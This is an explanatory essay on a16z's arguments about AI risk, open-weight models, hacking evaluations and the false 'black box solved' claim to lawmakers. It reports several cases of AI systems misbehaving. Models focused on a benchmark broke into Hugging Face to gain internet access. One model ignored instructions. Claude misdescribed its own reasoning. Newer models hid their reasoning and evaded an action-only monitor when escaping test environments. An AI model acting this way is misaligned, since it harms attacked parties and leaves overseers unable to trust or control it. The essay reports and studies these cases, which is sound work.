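The models that attacked Hugging Face had such a goal. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. They put a lot of computing power into reaching the internet because access was useful for the task, and they didn't need a survival instinct for that. People who fear extinction expect something similar from much more capable systems, because almost any task is easier with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

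Andreessen could reply that people set the task and weakened the refusals, so this was a tool that malfunctioned, and that people then caught it. That is fair, and a break-in at one company is very far from extinction. But the dispute is then about how often such tools malfunction, how much damage they can do and how reliably people can stop them. Andreessen complained in the same essay that believers in extinction risk had no testable hypothesis, but researchers can now test at least some of these questions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. Andreessen may be right that extinction is very unlikely, but he would have to show it from how AI systems behave.

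### "Math and code"

Andreessen's essay also contrasts AI with plutonium, which is hard to get. AI is math and code, he writes, the easiest material in the world to come by. Anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, so he argues that stopping its spread would take a world government that monitored every computer. He would rather prosecute people who misuse AI, since most misuse is already illegal, and use AI to strengthen defenses.

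The history of encryption gives his argument some support. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. The software spread abroad anyway, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the limits.

He is right about weights that are already online, and Amodei agrees that nobody can take them back. But making a model is much harder than copying one. Relatively few companies have enough chips to train a leading model, and their governments know where those companies are. Some already hold models back. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A government could require such delays without monitoring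 every computer, but only from developers within its reach.

Punishing misuse also has gaps, because it only works on people the police can identify and arrest. Hugging Face didn't know who was attacking it, or with which model, until OpenAI came forward, and the attack turned out to be a test that had gone wrong. Other attackers may live in countries that won't extradite them. Society can probably tolerate these gaps for fraud and most hacking, because victims can usually recover, but it can't tolerate them for misuse that could cause a pandemic. Governments already make this distinction elsewhere. They let people buy kitchen knives and punish stabbings, but they restrict explosives before anyone misuses them.

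### Marginal risk and the lag between closed and open models

The case for restricting a model depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the harm that releasing it adds. If a chatbot repeats something from a library book, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if the text looks alarming. The marginal risk is negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

The result also depends on what a new model is compared with. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so K3's release added about six steps. That is the right comparison for a decision about K3 alone, but a government that only looked at the latest release each time could approve many small increases without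 considering the total.

If someone else will publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, publishing today mostly adds four months of danger. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an average lag of four months on a broader index of abilities. Estimates for hacking are longer. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for recent open models, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Barry estimated 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

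These numbers can be checked against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. If open models lag by 4.4 months, an open equivalent should have appeared around 20 August, or by September if the estimate is a little off.

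An open model, Kimi K3, completed the network sooner than that, in 1 of 10 attempts and with the same limit on how much text it could process. Its developer had promised to release the weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos, and TechInformed confirms the release.

K3 wasn't really Mythos's equal, though. It completed 17 steps on average, which is closer to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, than to Mythos's 22. These averages are more informative than the difference between one success in ten and three in ten, since chance would often produce a gap that size between equally good models.

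GLM-5.3's weights came out about a month after K3's, and Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos "have now arrived". They based this on GLM-5.3's ability to build working attacks on software flaws by itself, which is only part of what The Last Ones tests. Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 lower, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which probably predate Mythos. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. So by September an open model could do at least a rough version of what Mythos had done, but whether any had fully caught up depends on the measure.

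This supports a16z's view that holding back one model won't keep an ability from the public for long. Lawfare had already noted how quickly free models were improving at such work. The models that nearly caught up were also Chinese, so an American law against releasing weights wouldn't have stopped their release.

Events in the same months support the critics. Project Glasswing's participants were using Mythos to find those 10,000 vulnerabilities, and if Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model before defenders could repair most of them. Withholding the weights gave defenders a head start, which helps to the extent that people install the repairs.

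K3's low success rate is only partly reassuring. AISI estimated that one full run at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so if K3's costs are similar, an attacker could afford to try many networks. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a much harder target.

Closed models have since solved a harder test than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and that they succeeded in every completed run. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, an open model that can do the same should appear between April and July 2027.

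## Was a16z right to tell lawmakers that the "black box" problem was solved?

a16z was wrong to say the problem was solved. In 2023 nobody could explain why a large AI model gave one answer rather than another, and researchers can still do so only in part. The firm made the claim in at least four documents, addressed to the US Senate, President Biden and the House of Lords, and its argument that open models are safe depends on it.

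### Four documents, two wordings

The claim appears in these documents, in rough date order:

- On 24 October 2023 Andreessen told senators, in his written statement for Schumer's forum, that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".
- Andreessen, Horowitz and the other signers of the letter to Biden used different words: "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The letter was public by 3 November, when McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, wrote a blog post in support of it.
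- On 6 December Martin Casado gave another Senate forum, this one on "doomsday scenarios", the same sentence as Andreessen in his *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023).
- a16z's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, which Parliament's website lists as written evidence 127070, has the wording of the Biden letter.

The date of a16z's evidence to the Lords is the hardest to establish. The committee's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. But Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, place the submission after the Biden letter, and a document-sharing site dates a partial copy 8 January, presumably 2024. So a16z probably sent it in the last two months of 2023, and could have done so before or after Casado's statement.

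None of the four names the advance that supposedly solved the problem. The firm also seems to have reused its text. Casado told the Senate that open source gives academics a "license-free laboratory", and in Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* this became an "unbounded laboratory". Whoever adapted the passage on China for British readers changed several references to the United States but left in the claim that "America's AI leadership is crucial". People may have carried over the black-box sentence in the same way, rewording it without asking whether it was true.

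### What the claim was for

Casado's statement shows why the sentence was included. He compares open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people who "pore over each line" looking for flaws. The obvious objection is that a model's weights have no lines to read, so inspection protects users only if inspectors can tell from the numbers what the model will do. He deals with this by declaring the black-box problem solved, "ensuring the integrity of open source code models".

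If that were true, the many-eyes argument would carry over fairly well from software to AI. An expert could download a model, find the part that would one day leak passwords or help a terrorist, and warn everyone. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on testing, which finds only the problems that somebody thinks to test for. Casado also told the senators that open scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary", but this meant relying on a kind of inspection that nobody yet knew how to do.

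A real solution would also have helped closed models, because their owners could have used the same methods on them.

Casado offers no data for the claim that the "black box" problem was solved, although earlier in the same statement he complains that people who warn about human extinction offer "minimal or no data".

### Carmack, Casado and the missing correction

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, rejected the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him as saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, an article Lovely co-wrote during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus".

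Two people on a16z's side then conceded that the claim was wrong. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, had signed the Biden letter but, by Yudkowsky and Soares's account, explained that he "hadn't proofread" it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but added that the issue didn't matter much to him. Casado also admitted the error when pressed.

These reports come from opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their page to accompany a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Lovely's article accuses a16z of lying throughout its campaign against SB 1047. But the reports quote Carmack directly and agree about Casado. a16z and Casado didn't answer the request for comment.

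Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signer contacted the US or UK government to correct the claim. According to Lovely, Casado still had the claim pinned on his Twitter page months after his concession.

Carmack's explanation and the recycled text suggest that at least some of the people involved were careless rather than lying. Casado is harder to excuse because he has a doctorate in computer science and invests in AI infrastructure, but there is no record of what he believed in 2023. The later conduct is easier to judge, because once Casado knew the claim was false, he could have written to the Senate in a few minutes.

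### The Lords were not persuaded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report on 2 February, and a16z could welcome parts of it. The committee warned that regulatory capture was a real and growing danger, and wanted rules that wouldn't stifle low-risk open models.

But they declined to favor open models over closed ones. They saw a credible security risk in very capable open models spreading beyond anyone's control, but thought an outright ban would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. Parliament also didn't present the models as fully understood. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), a summary published the same day, mentions people who worry that "we are building machines that will exceed our understanding and control".

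### What researchers could explain in October 2023

The most likely candidate for the unnamed advance is "Towards Monosemanticity", a paper that Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published in early October 2023, about three weeks before Andreessen's statement. The paper reported an impressive result on a very small model.

The difficulty it tackled is that a model's neurons often seem to do several jobs. A neuron here is a unit inside the model that produces one number for each fragment of text. In Anthropic's test model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing that it was active told the researchers very little. They suspected that the model was storing more concepts than it had neurons, by spreading each concept over several of them. They tried to separate the concepts like this:

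1. They trained a language model with a single layer, containing 512 neurons. They ran it on a large collection of text and recorded the 512 numbers each time, for about 8 billion text fragments.
2. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to turn each list of 512 numbers, x, into a longer list of "features", f, and then to rebuild the original list from it. The version they studied most closely had 4,096 features.
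3. Training pushed down the quantity ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|, where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so the network learns to describe each fragment with only a few of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two.
4. They looked at which texts activated each feature. Many features had one clear theme, such as DNA sequences, Hebrew script or legal language.

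To check their own judgment, the researchers had a person score how well a single explanation fitted each feature or neuron, without telling the scorer which was which. On a scale up to 14, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. When the researchers put the rebuilt numbers back into the model, it kept about 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer had provided.

So even in this tiny model, about a fifth of what the layer contributed was missing from the explanation. Real models were also much larger. The biggest version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of that summer, has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.3 million neurons in total, roughly 4,500 times as many as Anthropic's test model. The number of layers matters as much as the number of neurons, because later layers build on the results of earlier ones. A list of concepts doesn't explain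 how the model combines them into an answer.

Anthropic's researchers knew this. When they applied the method to a commercial model in May 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it had been "a major concern" in 2023 whether the method would work at that scale.

Researchers have argued over whether the field's publicity encouraged the mistake. One critic of Anthropic's work suggested in May 2024 that triumphant announcements had helped give policymakers the idea that the problem was solved. Others replied that the company had been clear about how much remained to be done, and that a16z alone was responsible for the error. The critic accepted much of this but still thought that sweeping summaries had contributed somewhat.

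The timing weakens the complaint, because some of the language the critic objected to dates from May 2024, months after a16z's documents. The complaint applies better to the October 2023 announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". A hopeful investor could read that as "solved in principle". But Anthropic was still describing an obstacle, and anyone preparing a statement for the Senate could have asked one of the researchers.

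### From one layer to a quarter of the prompts

The May 2024 work showed that the method could scale. Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that at about the same time Sam Altman told a summit in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability".

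In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, surveyed what specialists in the field still couldn't do. Its many contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere, and included Nanda and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI. Biderman had been a guest at the same Senate forum as Andreessen.

Two months later Anthropic published circuit tracing, a way to follow a model's steps as well as its concepts. Its researchers built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku that used readable features in place of neurons, and mapped which features activated which others on the way to an answer. One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first, then combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the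 model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the step they had found was real and not just a plausible story.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations covered only part of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words. This is a big improvement on 2023, but it would still be hard to vouch for a model's safety when only about a quarter of its answers can be explained.

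The same project also showed that researchers can't rely on simply asking the model to explain itself. Fortune (2025) reports cases in which Claude answered an easy question almost instantly and then described a calculation it had supposedly done. Josh Batson of Anthropic said the team's tools found "no evidence at all of this having occurred".

In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei wrote that most people had believed for decades that nobody could see inside AI models, until researchers such as Chris Olah began studying them piece by piece. He was optimistic, and hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model. But he also wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a line Tech Policy Press quotes in an article on the "black box myth".

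That article offers a possible defense of a16z by separating what people know about language models, such as that they respond to text by generating similar text, from what is opaque, the workings of the connected neurons. Perhaps a16z meant only that the general mechanism is understood, which is true but had been true for years and wasn't a "recent advance". The documents also refer specifically to the reasoning behind a model's conclusions, which is the opaque part.

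Some specialists became less ambitious after 2024. In a March conversation, *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), Nanda discussed findings that sparse autoencoders did not do especially well against simpler methods on practical tasks. By December, his team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now works on narrower problems where it can check whether a technique helps.

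### The argument over neurons in 2026

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the most optimistic claim since a16z's. He had helped develop the view that neurons are tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that he and his colleagues misread the early evidence, and that people can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. For example, researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition model. With ordinary improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

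Nanda publicly disagreed within days, objecting that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

Goodfire followed up in November with a technical paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). It found that only a few neurons matter at any moment and that short descriptions can predict when neurons fire. In one test on a Qwen model, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

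This result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each text fragment rose about twentyfold. Based on the sizes of those two models, the number rose from roughly 14,000 to nearly 290,000. Each neuron may well have a function that makes sense, but no person can keep track of 290,000 of them for every fragment of text.

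Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship program, found support for Cammarata's side in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model responds to two things that seem unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

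If Cammarata is right, large models in 2023 were easier to understand than almost anyone believed. That still wouldn't make a16z right, because it told lawmakers that the industry had already solved the problem, and nobody had these results then. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Knowing what most neurons do also isn't the same as knowing what a model will do in an untested situation.

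Meanwhile, another way of checking on models has been getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, partly because they can't read the internals well enough. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to break out of weakly secured test environments, newer models were more likely to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI believes no other method can yet fully make up for the loss of visible reasoning.

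### What a16z could have said

a16z could have made a true claim that would still have helped its case: open weights let outsiders do interpretability research.

Yudkowsky, a critic of a16z, describes a good example from December 2024. Many models at the time answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, looked inside a small Llama model as it made this mistake and found strong activity in places associated with the September 11 attacks, calendar dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded, but pointed out that such a mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. Transluce could do this work because Meta had published the model's weights.

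Many others are doing similar work. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, hosts tools for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight models. The contributors of these tools include individual researchers, Fudan University and Alibaba. Even researchers at Anthropic use other companies' open models, as Shone and Dunlap did. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the commenter testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the big labs can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on the labs' unpublished designs.

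Anthropic did much of the best-known research of this kind on its own closed models, but open models let many more people take part and check one another's results, as inneratom-ai did with Goodfire's. That is a good reason for lawmakers to protect researchers' access to weights and to fund their work. It doesn't justify telling lawmakers that inspection has made safety rules unnecessary, because researchers are still trying to make that kind of inspection possible.

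Some of what outsiders find is also bad news for open release. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap show that neurons can help an auditor find behaviors hidden in an open model. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who relies on one of them before publishing a model may still be releasing that knowledge.
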